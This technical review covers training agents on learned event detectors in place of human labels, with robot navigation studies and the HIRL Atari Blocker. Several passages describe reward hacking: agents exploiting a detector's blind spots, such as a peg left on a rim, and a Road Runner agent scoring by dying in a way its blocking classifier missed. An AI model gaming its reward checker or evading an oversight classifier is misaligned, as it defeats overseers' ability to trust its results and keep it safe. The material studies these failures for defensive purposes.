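# Training agents on learned event detectors instead of human labels

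## What an event detector is and how it can replace a human label

An event detector is a program that takes sensor data or another record of behaviour and reports whether a particular event happened, such as a collision, a lane departure, a broken rule, a peg being pushed fully into its hole or a software agent completing an errand. Engineers use these reports to train agents, which are robots or programs that act in an environment and improve with experience. Training requires judgements of what the agent did, and a detector can make many thousands of them without a person watching, although the agent learns from the incorrect judgements as well as the correct ones.

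### Training by reward and the cost of labels

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Smart and Kaelbling's *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* describes this process as a series of discrete steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that reflects how good the action was in the very short term. From many such steps, a learning algorithm estimates what each action is worth in the long run, counting distant rewards for less than immediate ones. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, which is now usually a neural network. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode.

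The procedure doesn't specify where the reward comes from. In a video game or a simulator, the software that runs the world can compute it. A robot on a factory floor has no such software, so a person could instead watch each episode and mark it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) called using human feedback directly as reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a model was fitted to those comparisons, and the agent was trained on the model's output. People then had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The model estimated which behaviour people preferred, which is less clearly defined than whether an event occurred, but an event detector reduces human labelling in the same way.

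Many robotics teams still rely on people to label their data. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a policy that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes, and its training method needs a success label for every episode. One round of T-shirt folding took 300 attempts on four robots, and one round of box assembly took 960, including 360 in which a human operator could intervene. The paper lists its reliance on human labelling among the things to improve. In *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen had one operator supervise three robot stations, rearrange the objects by hand before each attempt, and sort all 3,118 attempts into successes, poor-quality successes and failures. A person can label a few thousand episodes this way, but every new task and every further round of training requires more labelling.

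### From bumpers to image classifiers

Here, an event is something relevant to the task that either did or did not happen in an episode. Ground truth is what actually happened, as determined by a person or process other than the detector.

The simplest detectors are sensor rules, which apply a fixed threshold to a measurement. For example, a robot can log a collision whenever its bumper switch closes. *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used sensor rules instead of human labels on a small outdoor robot. Off-road, the software recorded a collision when the motion sensor showed a sudden drop in acceleration and turning rate, and bumpy ground when the turning rate passed a set level.

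Robot learning started with signals like these. In *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning* (1991), Prescott and Mayhew trained a simulated vehicle that steered by only three distance readings and received a negative signal at each collision. A vehicle rewarded only for avoiding collisions would do best to stand still or drive in a small safe circle, so they added a reward for keeping up speed. After 50,000 training steps, the average distance between collisions had risen from about 0.9 metres to 47.4 metres. In 2002 Smart and Kaelbling trained a real robot with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle, and remarked that rewards in robotics often correspond to physical events. But a bumper can't detect many of the events that matter. To teach robots about lanes and doorways, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, in *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*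 (2018), used neural networks that detect them in camera images, and tested the method on a simulated car and a radio-controlled one.

A network of that kind is a learned detector because it gets its rule from examples. Someone still has to label those examples, so a detector reduces the human work but doesn't eliminate it. For the doorway detector, Kahn and colleagues labelled 345 images by hand, 0.2% of what the robot had collected. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a separate success classifier for each of four industrial insertion tasks, using about 4,500 camera images per task. An operator moved the robot through short trial runs and held down a button whenever the part was properly in place. The images from those moments, about 1,500 of them, became examples of success, and the rest became examples of failure. The operator also staged hard negatives, which are failures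 that closely resemble success, such as a part halfway in, a part seated on one side only, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. According to Johannsmeier and Narang, these examples made the reward considerably more reliable.

The choice of examples can also spoil a detector. In the recordings that Selvaraj and colleagues released, a successful attempt stops at the moment of completion, while a failed one continues until the operator ends it, so length alone is enough to predict the label. A classifier trained on the raw recordings could score very well by using length and idle motion, but it would then be useless for judging an attempt still in progress. Selvaraj and colleagues warn users to cut the recordings to matching lengths before training.

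Unlike an event detector, which detects whether a collision has occurred, an event predictor estimates whether one will occur if the agent carries out the actions it is considering. The two are often used in sequence because a detector's outputs are convenient training data for a predictor.

### Four ways a detector's output enters training

One use of a detector is to label training data for an event predictor. In the 2018 method of Kahn and colleagues, the robot drives around and records what it sees and does. Detectors then label the events at each time step of the recording. A network trained on these labels learns to predict which events will follow from the current camera view and a series of planned actions. To drive, the robot searches for the series of actions with the best predicted outcome, carries out the first action and plans again. The robot doesn't use the detector while driving,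 but the predictor has learned from the detector's labels what counts as a doorway or a lane.

A detector's output can also serve as the reward. Johannsmeier and Narang's classifier gives each camera observation a score between 0 and 1, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if the score is above 0.85 and no reward otherwise. This is a success detector, which increases the agent's reward when it detects an event. A violation detector reduces the reward, for example by triggering a penalty when it detects a collision.

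In a third arrangement, the detector determines which data are used, for example by ending the episode. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate how many steps remain until the goal, and ended the episode as a success once that estimate fell below a very small threshold. Otherwise, much of the data would show a robot sitting idle after finishing the task. Automatic stopping also allowed one operator to monitor several robots at once. *Robometer* (2026) also uses its reward model to end episodes, with a cut-off at 240 steps if the model detects no success.

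The detector can also act as a filter, so that the policy learns to imitate only the episodes that pass. *DreamVLA* (2026) builds its first set of examples for a humanoid robot this way, but with a fixed test of success instead of a learned one. It notes that difficult scenes may yield fewer accepted episodes, and that smooth successes may contain little recovery from mistakes. Even a filter that made no errors would therefore bias the training data towards easy cases.

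Lastly, the output can be used to block an action. A program checks each action the policy proposes before the agent carries it out, and substitutes a safe one if it classifies the proposed action as dangerous. Blocking is meant to prevent an accident, whereas a penalty arrives only afterward. The program's errors therefore have immediate effects. If it misses a dangerous action, the accident happens, and if it blocks a harmless one, the agent loses a usable option.

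### Misses, false alarms and rare events

A detector can miss an event that happened (a false negative) or report one that did not happen (a false positive, or false alarm). Misses lower recall, which is the share of real events that the detector reports, and false alarms lower precision, which is the share of its reports that are real events.

A detector can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in about half of its reports. Suppose a collision detector processes 100,000 short clips, 1% of which show a collision. Its recall is 95%, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other clips.

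| | Collision | No collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 950 | 990 | 1,940 |
| Not reported | 50 | 98,010 | 98,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 950 of the 1,000 collisions. It also reports collisions in 1% of the other 99,000 clips, which makes 990 false alarms. Only 950 of its 1,940 reports are correct, so its precision is 49%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when events are this rare, because a program that never reported a collision would be correct on 99% of the clips, slightly more than this detector's 98.96%.

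The cause is the rarity of the event. If $p$ is the share of clips with a collision, $r$ the recall and $f$ the rate of false alarms on the remaining clips, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

The same detector has a precision of 91% when collisions occur in 10% of clips, but only 9% when they occur in 0.1% of clips. As a robot learns to drive well, its collisions become rarer, so a larger share of its penalties are false alarms. A success detector has this problem early in training instead. At these error rates, an agent that completes the task in one episode out of a hundred would collect about half of its rewards for failures.

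### Undeserved credit

Whether a miss or a false alarm is the more dangerous error depends on what the report does to the agent's reward.

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Success detector | A completed task earns nothing | A failed task earns the reward |
| Violation detector | A violation costs nothing | Harmless behaviour costs reward |

A false alarm from a success detector and a miss by a violation detector both let the agent do something bad and score better than it should. This report calls both errors undeserved credit. The type of detector therefore affects where to set the threshold. A high threshold, like the 0.85 used by Johannsmeier and Narang, makes a success detector report success less often, which reduces undeserved credit but leaves some successes unrewarded. The same threshold on a collision detector would let more collisions go unpunished.

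A filter that selects training examples can give undeserved credit, just as a reward can. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot with a crude success check based only on the robot's own joint readings, and compared the check's results with the true positions of the objects. Of 500 cube transfers that passed the check, 238 had failed, as had 159 of 500 peg insertions that passed. Bedi disturbed the objects on purpose to produce failures, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often such checks pass failures on real robots. But if the check were used as a filter, all of these failures would enter the training set as good examples, and a policy trained to imitate the set would imitate them too.

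The two opposite errors, failing to reward a success and penalizing a harmless act, cause a different kind of damage. The outdoor robot of Kahn and colleagues also carried a laser range-finder, and a rule that counted any nearby object as a collision worked in the city. In the countryside, the same rule counted grass as a collision. A robot trained with those labels would have learned to avoid meadows it could easily cross, so the team switched to the motion sensor off-road. If false alarms of this kind are common enough, an agent does best by not moving, which is the solution Prescott and Mayhew had to rule out.

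### Blind spots, and data that change during training

The laser rule's error was systematic, because it would have misjudged grass every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors for language models that learn from an automatic checker of their answers. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the particular answer. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the detector repeatedly gets a recognisable type of situation or behaviour wrong.

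A detector's blind spots often depend on what it can sense. When Bedi trained a second detector to pick out the false successes, a version that used only joint motion caught 65% of the failed peg insertions, while one that used the final camera image caught 94%. The 65% would probably be lower on a real robot, because the simulated joint readings had no noise. Camera-based models also have blind spots. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward, another model that scores robot behaviour from images, often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot was handling the wrong object.

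An agent can learn to cause a detector's systematic errors but not its random ones, because nothing it does makes a random error more likely. For example, a success detector might wrongly accept a peg resting on the rim of the hole. Early in training the policy seldom leaves a peg there, so a test on early episodes finds few false alarms. But each time it does, the agent receives the full reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more frequent. Eventually many episodes end with a peg on the rim, and the rate of false alarms rises even though the detector has not changed. *CriticHack* (2026) found this pattern in a robot task with drawers, where failures involving the wrong object rose together with successes.

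Unlike most classifiers in everyday use, a detector in a training loop affects the data it judges, because the policy changes in response to its judgements. Even without a loophole like the rim, the detector's task tends to get harder, since near misses replace clumsy failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on language models, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. An error rate measured before training may not hold for the finished policy, which may no longer produce the kinds of episodes used to measure it.

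The problem can't be detected from the reward, because the reward comes from the same detector and rises whether the agent is improving or exploiting a mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that, for language models, the information observable during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts. The paper's correction requires audits, which separately check whether some of the answers are right. For a robot, the equivalent is to check what actually happened in a sample of episodes, using a human observer or a sensor that plays no part in the reward, and to keep checking as the policy changes.

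## Mobile robots that learn from detected collisions, lanes and doors

A mobile robot can drive around and record data for hours without help, but the raw recording doesn't mark where the lanes and doors are. In 2018 Kahn and colleagues used image-based detectors to add these labels automatically, in a method called composable action-conditioned predictors, or CAPs. Two later projects from the same Berkeley laboratory kept the method but changed the source of the labels. BADGR used sensor rules, and LaND used the moments when a person took over the controls. All three are no longer current, but some newer systems still predict events from planned actions and get their labels in other ways.

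### From detecting an event to predicting it

CAPs follows the sequence from the previous section: recording, labelling, predicting and planning. The robot records its camera images, other sensor readings and actions four times a second. It can use any driving policy, even a random one, as long as the events of interest occur in the recording.

The labels for speed, heading and collisions come directly from the robot's sensors. For lanes and doors, Kahn and colleagues trained a segmentation network, which sorts an image's pixels into categories such as road or door. The simulator supplied labelled training images for the simulated city, and a person labelled images from the real building.

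The prediction network takes as its input the current state $s_t$, which includes the four most recent images, and a list of $H$ planned actions, $A_t^H$. Its output is an estimate $\hat e^{(i)}_{t+h}$ of each event $i$ at each of the next $H$ time steps. In the city and the building $H$ was 12, so the predictions reached three seconds ahead. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the total difference between predictions and labels over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

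$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(s_t,\,A_t^H,\,E_t)\in\mathcal D}\;\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left\|\hat e^{(i)}_{t+h}-e^{(i)}_{t+h}\right\|$$

Here $E_t$ is the set of labels $e^{(i)}_{t+h}$ for one stretch of driving. For lanes and doors, each label is the detector's output, so the loss is lowest when the predictor reproduces that output, including its errors.

For planning, the user defines the reward as a weighted sum over the predicted events. An optimiser samples many sequences of actions, computes the predicted reward of each, and concentrates its search around the best ones.

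The weights enter only at the planning stage, so a user can change the task without retraining the predictor. Kahn and colleagues tested this in a simulated forest against two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action directly. All three methods learned to follow a circular path. On new winding paths, CAPs succeeded in 75% of runs, while the two versions of Q-learning succeeded in 0% and 8.3%.

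### Keeping to a lane in a simulated city

The next test used CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to reach one of three destinations at 7 metres per second, stay in the right-hand lane and avoid crashing. It was trained on 800,000 time steps, or 2.3 days, of driving by another algorithm that was learning only to avoid collisions.

For each future step, the predictor estimated the probability of a collision $\hat c$, the speed $\hat v$, the heading $\hat\varphi$, whether the right lane was visible $\hat\ell$, and how far the centre of that lane lay from the centre of the image $\hat d$. The segmentation network supplied the labels for $\hat\ell$ and $\hat d$. With stars for the target speed and heading, the reward for a plan was

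$$R=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+H-1}\left[50\,(1-\hat c)-3\,\frac{|\hat v-v^*|}{v^*}+5\,\hat\ell\,(1-|\hat d|)-\frac{5}{\pi}\,|\hat\varphi-\varphi^*|-0.15\,\|a^{\text{steer}}\|^2\right]$$

where everything inside the brackets refers to step $t'$, and the last term discourages sharp steering. Collisions dominate the sum. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of a collision costs 5 points, as much as the lane term can earn at its best.

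The lane term adds 5 points per step when the lane is visible and centred, and less as the lane moves towards the edge of the image. When the predictor predicts no visible lane, $\hat\ell$ is zero and so is the lane term, wherever the car is on the road. If that holds for every plan under consideration, only the other terms affect which plan the car follows. This is sensible at a junction, where there may be no lane to follow.

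A miss by the segmentation network has the same effect, however. If it regularly failed to find the lane in deep shadow, the predictor would learn that shaded streets have no lane. The planner would then give no points for keeping to the lane there, and would favour any plans that led out of the shade to a lane the network could detect.

Kahn and colleagues ran each method 15 times, five for each destination.

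| | Q-learning | Q-learning, parts of the reward learned separately | CAPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a crash | 7% | 0% | 73% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Share of driving in the right lane | 98% | 100% | 74% |

The two baselines have the best lane scores, although they crashed in 29 of their 30 runs. This is probably because the lane score covers only what a car did before its run ended, so a car that follows its lane until it hits something can score 100%. CAPs usually kept driving, through turns and junctions where keeping to the lane is harder and sometimes impossible.

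The incentives also differed. The baselines' reward for perfect lane position was ten times their penalty for standing still, while for CAPs the ratio was only five to three. A fair comparison would need lane scores for a stretch of road that all three methods completed, but the baselines rarely got far enough.

### Looking for doors in a real building

For the real-world test, a radio-controlled car drove around one floor of a university building for 11 hours and recorded 158,400 time steps. The door detector was trained on the 345 hand-labelled images from this dataset, then computed the fraction of each remaining image that a door filled.

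The car had to drive a 75-metre loop with five junctions, following instructions about which way to turn. Over five trials, it covered 98% of the route on average and finished four without a crash. Including the door term in the reward raised the average share of the camera image filled by doors from 6.9% to 8.1%, a relative increase of 17%. The predictor was the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that a detector's labels can change what a robot does.

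But the experiment was small and took place on the floor where the car had trained. If the segmentation network also measured the result, the 17% includes anything it mistook for a door. Such averages can again be misleading, since one baseline had a door score of 7.0% after covering only 5.5% of the route.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had treated the detectors' output as ground truth although "learned models are inherently fallible", and they left the handling of uncertain labels to future work. The simulator held the true position of every lane in the simulated city, so they could have measured the effect of labeling errors by training one predictor on the true labels and another on the network's labels, then comparing the driving. They reported results only for the network's labels.

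### Bumps and tall grass

Sensor readings can also replace hand-made image labels. In *Learning an Image-based Obstacle Detector With Automatic Acquisition of Training Data*, Toniolo, Guzzi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the readings of a small robot's five proximity sensors from camera images. The robot gathered the training data by itself. Robots without proximity sensors could then use the network to detect obstacles.

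Two years after CAPs, Kahn and colleagues took the same approach outdoors in BADGR. Rules applied to the robot's sensor readings labelled collisions and bumpy ground, and a position estimate recorded where the robot went. The robot wandered for 42 hours, 34 in urban surroundings and 8 off-road, changing speed and direction randomly but gradually. When a rule detected a collision, the robot backed up, turned and continued. A person had to help only when this failed, for example when the robot had flipped over.

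The predictor and planner worked much as in CAPs. In the urban test, BADGR reached its goal in all 25 runs, as did a conventional policy that drove towards the goal and avoided anything its lidar, a laser range-finder, registered as an obstacle. BADGR's ride was smoother, with an average bumpiness of 8.7 against 13.3 for the lidar policy. When Kahn and colleagues removed the bumpiness penalty from BADGR's reward, its average rose to 15.0, so the improvement came from the learned bumpiness predictions. The robot had learned to keep to paved paths without anyone labelling them.

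Lidar also supplied BADGR's collision labels in urban areas, where it could detect an obstacle before the robot damaged any property. Off-road, lidar gave false alarms on grass, so the labels came only from the motion sensor, which responds when something actually stops the robot.

The lidar policy had the same false alarms when it drove off-road. It almost never crashed, but it sometimes failed to reach the goal. Once, surrounded by tall grass, the robot turned a full circle on the spot without finding an opening and classified itself as trapped. Another time, it took a long detour to avoid a few strands of grass. BADGR drove through passable grass and reached the goal 1.2 times as fast on average.

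This comparison is indirect evidence about training, because the lidar policy used its sensor while driving and had learned nothing from lidar labels. Kahn and colleagues did not train a second BADGR on lidar labels off-road. But a short calculation gives the likely result. For a given view and plan, BADGR's predictor learns how often the detector labels such cases as collisions. If the plan really leads to a collision with probability $p$, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the predicted probability approaches

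$$q = r\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (r-f)\,p.$$

When $r$ and $f$ are the same everywhere, the errors do little harm because the plans stay in the right order, and planning depends mostly on that order. For example, with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, $q$ is 0.01 for a perfectly safe plan, 0.48 for a plan with an even chance of a crash, and 0.95 for a certain crash.

In tall grass, however, the lidar rule's false-alarm rate is close to 1, and so is $q$ for every plan that enters the grass, even a harmless one. BADGR's reward function would make this worse, because a predicted collision also sets the penalties for bumpiness and for heading away from the goal to their maximum, so that avoiding collisions always comes first. In the middle of a meadow, every plan would get the same worst possible score, so the scores would not help the robot choose a plan that led to its goal.

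### Only what the robot has felt

Kahn and colleagues state two assumptions behind BADGR. The robot can learn only about events it has experienced and can measure with its own sensors, and it must be acceptable for the robot to experience those events, including the harmful ones.

The first assumption excludes lane departures, which a motion sensor can't detect, and any danger too rare to occur in 42 hours of data. The second excludes some of the most important events near people, such as hitting a pedestrian, because a robot can't be allowed to cause them in order to learn. BADGR's tests had no moving people or vehicles. A classifier that blocks catastrophic actions, such as the one for Atari games in the next section, is one way around the second problem.

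Within those limits, the robot improved with experience. In an unfamiliar area it crashed on every trial, but after three more hours of collecting and labelling its own data there, it reached the goal every time.

*Rapid Exploration for Open-World Navigation with Latent Goal Models* (Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) presented RECON, a system that learned to navigate towards a place shown in a photograph. Its dataset held more than 5,000 trajectories from nine environments, some of them from BADGR. RECON used BADGR's collision rules only to cut long random drives into pieces that ended in a collision. From these pieces, it learned which action leads towards a later image and how many time steps away that image is.

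Shah and colleagues called the collision detectors a weak source of supervision, and in this arrangement a single error does little harm. A false alarm only cuts a piece short. If the detector misses a collision, the piece may include time the robot spent stuck against a wall, which would make the places before and after it seem further apart than they are.

### A person's takeover as the label

A bystander can easily see some failures that a bump sensor can't detect. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) sent a robot along residential sidewalks while a person walked nearby with a remote control. The person switched off the robot's autonomy when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do any of these. They then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. Each of these takeovers, known as disengagements, became a label.

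The dataset covered 17.4 kilometres and 6 hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 metres. A predictor like BADGR's learned to estimate the probability of a disengagement from the camera image and the planned actions, and the robot chose the plan with the lowest total. Since most of the recording was uneventful, Kahn and colleagues made sure half the examples in each training batch ended in a disengagement.

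A bump sensor cannot detect two of the three reasons for a takeover. Driveways and streets are usually smooth, so BADGR's rules would have counted both as excellent ground. Streets are dangerous because cars use them, and a robot relying on its own sensors would discover this only when a car hit it. A person already knows the danger and can intervene early. A disengagement can therefore teach a robot about dangers that it has neither sensed nor experienced, so LaND needs neither of BADGR's assumptions.

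The label doesn't record why the person intervened, so a user can't later give streets and obstacles different weights, as CAPs would allow. Late or nervous takeovers also add errors to the data, as a faulty detector would. And someone has to follow the robot the whole time, which Kahn and colleagues called "both tedious and costly". They argued that the labels are still free for anyone who already tests robots with a safety operator, because the operator's interventions can be recorded.

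LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk. A policy that imitated the non-failing parts of the same training data averaged 13.4 metres, and an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0 metres. In a separate test on a 1.3-kilometre route, LaND's average rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres after it trained on its first drive there. Disengagements were both the training label and the test measure, so an operator's habits could affect both.

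### Indoor and sidewalk robots in 2026

People still record collisions by hand. In *DevGRU*, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) built an indoor robot that navigates by depth images, in which each pixel gives the distance to a surface. They trained an initial policy on about 10,000 samples of collision-free driving under remote control. They then let this policy drive in the same buildings while a human operator recorded every collision, which yielded about 10,000 more samples. For each collision, they computed a route that would have avoided it, and they trained a new policy on both sets. The new policy learned to imitate the corrected routes and received no penalty for collisions.

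DevGRU also contains a classifier that estimates the likelihood of a collision from a single depth image. The robot follows a series of waypoints, and errors in its estimated position can shift the waypoints towards a wall. When the classifier's estimate is high enough, the robot corrects all the remaining waypoints. The classifier only triggers this correction. It can't compare plans as CAPs did, because it receives no planned actions.

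Han and colleagues tested the robot on nine routes in places where it had not trained. They used a score that combines success with the directness of the path, where 1 is perfect. DevGRU averaged 0.80, against 0.60 for NavDP and 0.15 for ViNT, two existing navigation models. On two further routes, they added the components one at a time. The policy scored 0.25 without collision data, 0.49 with collision data, and 0.73 with both collision data and waypoint corrections.

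The recorded collisions clearly helped, though on few routes. The classifier's quality is unknown because Han and colleagues did not report its accuracy. Their comparison removed the correction altogether and did not test what happens when the classifier triggers it wrongly.

Researchers now also use takeovers to evaluate sidewalk robots. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports 4 interventions for its robot on a 400-metre route, compared with 19 and 11 for two versions of an older system. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a sidewalk policy on human preferences cut its intervention rate by 40%.

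### Labels for paths nobody drove

*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) is the current work most similar to CAPs and BADGR. Its model also takes images and planned actions, but it predicts how close the robot will come to the nearest obstacle. Lidar provides the training labels, and after training the robot drives with a single camera.

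These labels don't require a collision, because software can lay any path over a lidar scan and calculate the smallest distance to an obstacle, whether or not the robot ever drove there. The team labelled 50 generated paths for each of 278,518 scenes, plus the demonstrated path. BADGR's motion sensor could have labelled only the one path per scene that the robot had driven. But a lidar point on a blade of grass counts the same as one on a wall, so in a meadow these labels would bring back BADGR's false alarms. The tests used cardboard boxes as obstacles, so this problem didn't arise.

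Sharma and colleagues dealt with another kind of false alarm, in which the model rates a safe path as risky because it is too uncertain. Their training loss penalizes high risk scores for safe paths and low risk scores for unsafe ones, and the penalty for safe paths has ten times the weight. They also froze the collision model before training the driving policy. Otherwise, training could have lowered the predicted risk by changing the collision model instead of improving the driving.

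An earlier system, MonoMPC, evaluated each path from the current camera frame alone, so it didn't account for obstacles that had left the field of view. In one example, it classified a path as safe that passed 11.5 centimetres from an obstacle, measured from the robot's centre, when the safety limit was 35 centimetres. The new model uses two seconds of past images and classified the path correctly. In three test environments with 30 runs each, the robot collided in 7%, 3% and 0% of runs with the new system, compared with 37%, 23% and 70% with MonoMPC. The new system also has a better planner, so the longer memory accounts for only part of the difference.

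A robot's recent movements may also warn of collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots that follow verbal directions, compares how well several signals separate steps that end in a collision from steps that don't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Movement history scored between 0.862 and 0.981, mainly because a robot that has just failed to move forward will fail again if it repeats the command. Depth measurements scored between 0.759 and 0.832 and missed boundaries with no visible surface, but they can warn of a first contact, which movement history can't.

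### Off-road robots and the ground beside the track

BADGR learned mostly from events to avoid, such as collisions, while many off-road systems now learn from ground that a vehicle has already crossed. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) compared three models trained on labels made from such drives, each by a different method, with a fourth trained on human labels. They ran each model in turn on the same robot, over the same forest and gravel route, on one day. They also tested all four on a public set of annotated images, scored on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

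| Source of the labels | Driven without a person | Interventions | Score on annotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip, extended to the whole surface it lies on | 99.0% | 3 | 0.956 |
| Driven strip, extended to similar-looking patches | 97.7% | 3 | 0.948 |
| Human annotators | 96.3% | 7 | 0.985 |
| Driven strip only | 87.5% | 8 | 0.639 |

The strip-only model took its examples of impassable ground from the area outside the strip. Much of that ground was probably passable but the vehicle had not driven on it, so labelling it as an obstacle repeated BADGR's problem with grass. The resulting model was the worst by every measure. The best version treated only the sky as definitely impassable and gave no label to surfaces the vehicle had not touched.

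Bonilla and colleagues attribute the improvement to extending the labels beyond the driven strip. But this can produce the opposite error, because a whole surface counts as passable if at least 5% of it overlaps the strip. If a vehicle clips the edge of a thicket, the whole thicket could be labeled safe.

The model trained on human labels did best on the annotated images but worse than two of the others on the trail. Human annotators also provided the ground truth for the images, which may have favoured this model. The driving covered only one route on one day, so the difference between 3 and 7 interventions is only suggestive.

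Other teams have also dropped hand labelling. In *TravSUITE*, Triest and Shaban (2026) learn terrain costs through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that keeps learning as it drives and scores terrain by comparing its sensor data with data from smooth ground.

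These labels also depend on the vehicle that produced them. As Bonilla and colleagues point out, a robot that can crush brush will label it as passable, which will be wrong for a smaller robot that can't. Their training data came from an all-terrain vehicle, but they tested on a much smaller Husky. Their result is therefore about labels from another machine, although their conclusion describes labels collected by the robot itself.

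Khizar, Montagnon and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Obstacles Bend* that more data won't solve this, because such labels never describe the terrain separately from the robot. A bush can fill the same space as a rock, but whether a robot can push through it depends on how stiff its stems are. They propose measuring that stiffness directly, so that different robots can use the same measurement.

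An earlier sensor from the same group measures the force of a collision instead of only reporting whether one occurred. In *Feeling the Force*, Khizar, Laconte and colleagues (2025) stretched a wire across the front of a robot and calculated the vegetation's resistance from the wire's displacement. The force peaked at about 3 newtons before a sapling gave way and at 4.3 newtons in a patch of dense grass, close to the sensor's limit of 4.4. A navigation system could compare such readings with the resistance its robot can overcome. A person drove the robot in these trials, and Khizar and colleagues offer the measurements as a basis for future learning algorithms.

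## A classifier that blocks catastrophic actions in Atari games

BADGR had to experience collisions to learn to avoid them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents on three Atari games without the agents ever making a chosen kind of mistake. At first, a person watched the agent and blocked each dangerous action before it took effect. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. This worked in two of the games, but in the third the agent learned to earn points by dying in a way the classifier did not recognise.

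### From a human overseer to a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues called their method Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, or HIRL. In the first phase, of about 4.5 hours, an untrained agent plays a slowed-down game while a human overseer watches. At each step the overseer sees the game state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer sends the game a safe action $a^*$ instead and gives the agent a penalty $r^*$ in place of the usual reward. The software stores every pair $(s,a)$ with a label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

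The game then pauses while a neural network, which Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker, learns to predict these labels from the screen image and the proposed action. In the final phase, which lasts 12 to 24 hours at normal speed, the Blocker replaces and penalises actions as the person did. It never stops overseeing the agent and is not trained further.

The Blocker predicts whether the agent's next action would cause a catastrophe. It also detects the violations for which the agent is penalized, so when it misses one, the catastrophe happens and the agent receives no penalty.

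Atari games contain nothing truly catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome to forbid in each.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | The action "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
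| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Another action chosen by the agent | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. All three kinds of catastrophe can be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to play well. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

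The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there. But entering a forbidden strip of the screen is a very simple kind of catastrophe, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work in harder cases.

Blocking did not appear to slow learning, and the HIRL agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) later proved that training behind a safety filter need not reduce final performance if the filter keeps the agent out of every unsafe state and stays on after training. A learned classifier only approximates such a filter.

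### Setting the threshold

The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, and the software blocks any action that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more catastrophes but also blocks more harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues wanted to miss almost no catastrophes, so they recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game.

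Suppose the lowest score for any recorded catastrophe is 0.2. A threshold of 0.01 would catch all of them, but it might block so many ordinary moves that the agent could not play. A threshold of 0.19 would catch the same catastrophes with fewer false alarms. Either threshold could still miss a new kind of catastrophe, which might score 0.005.

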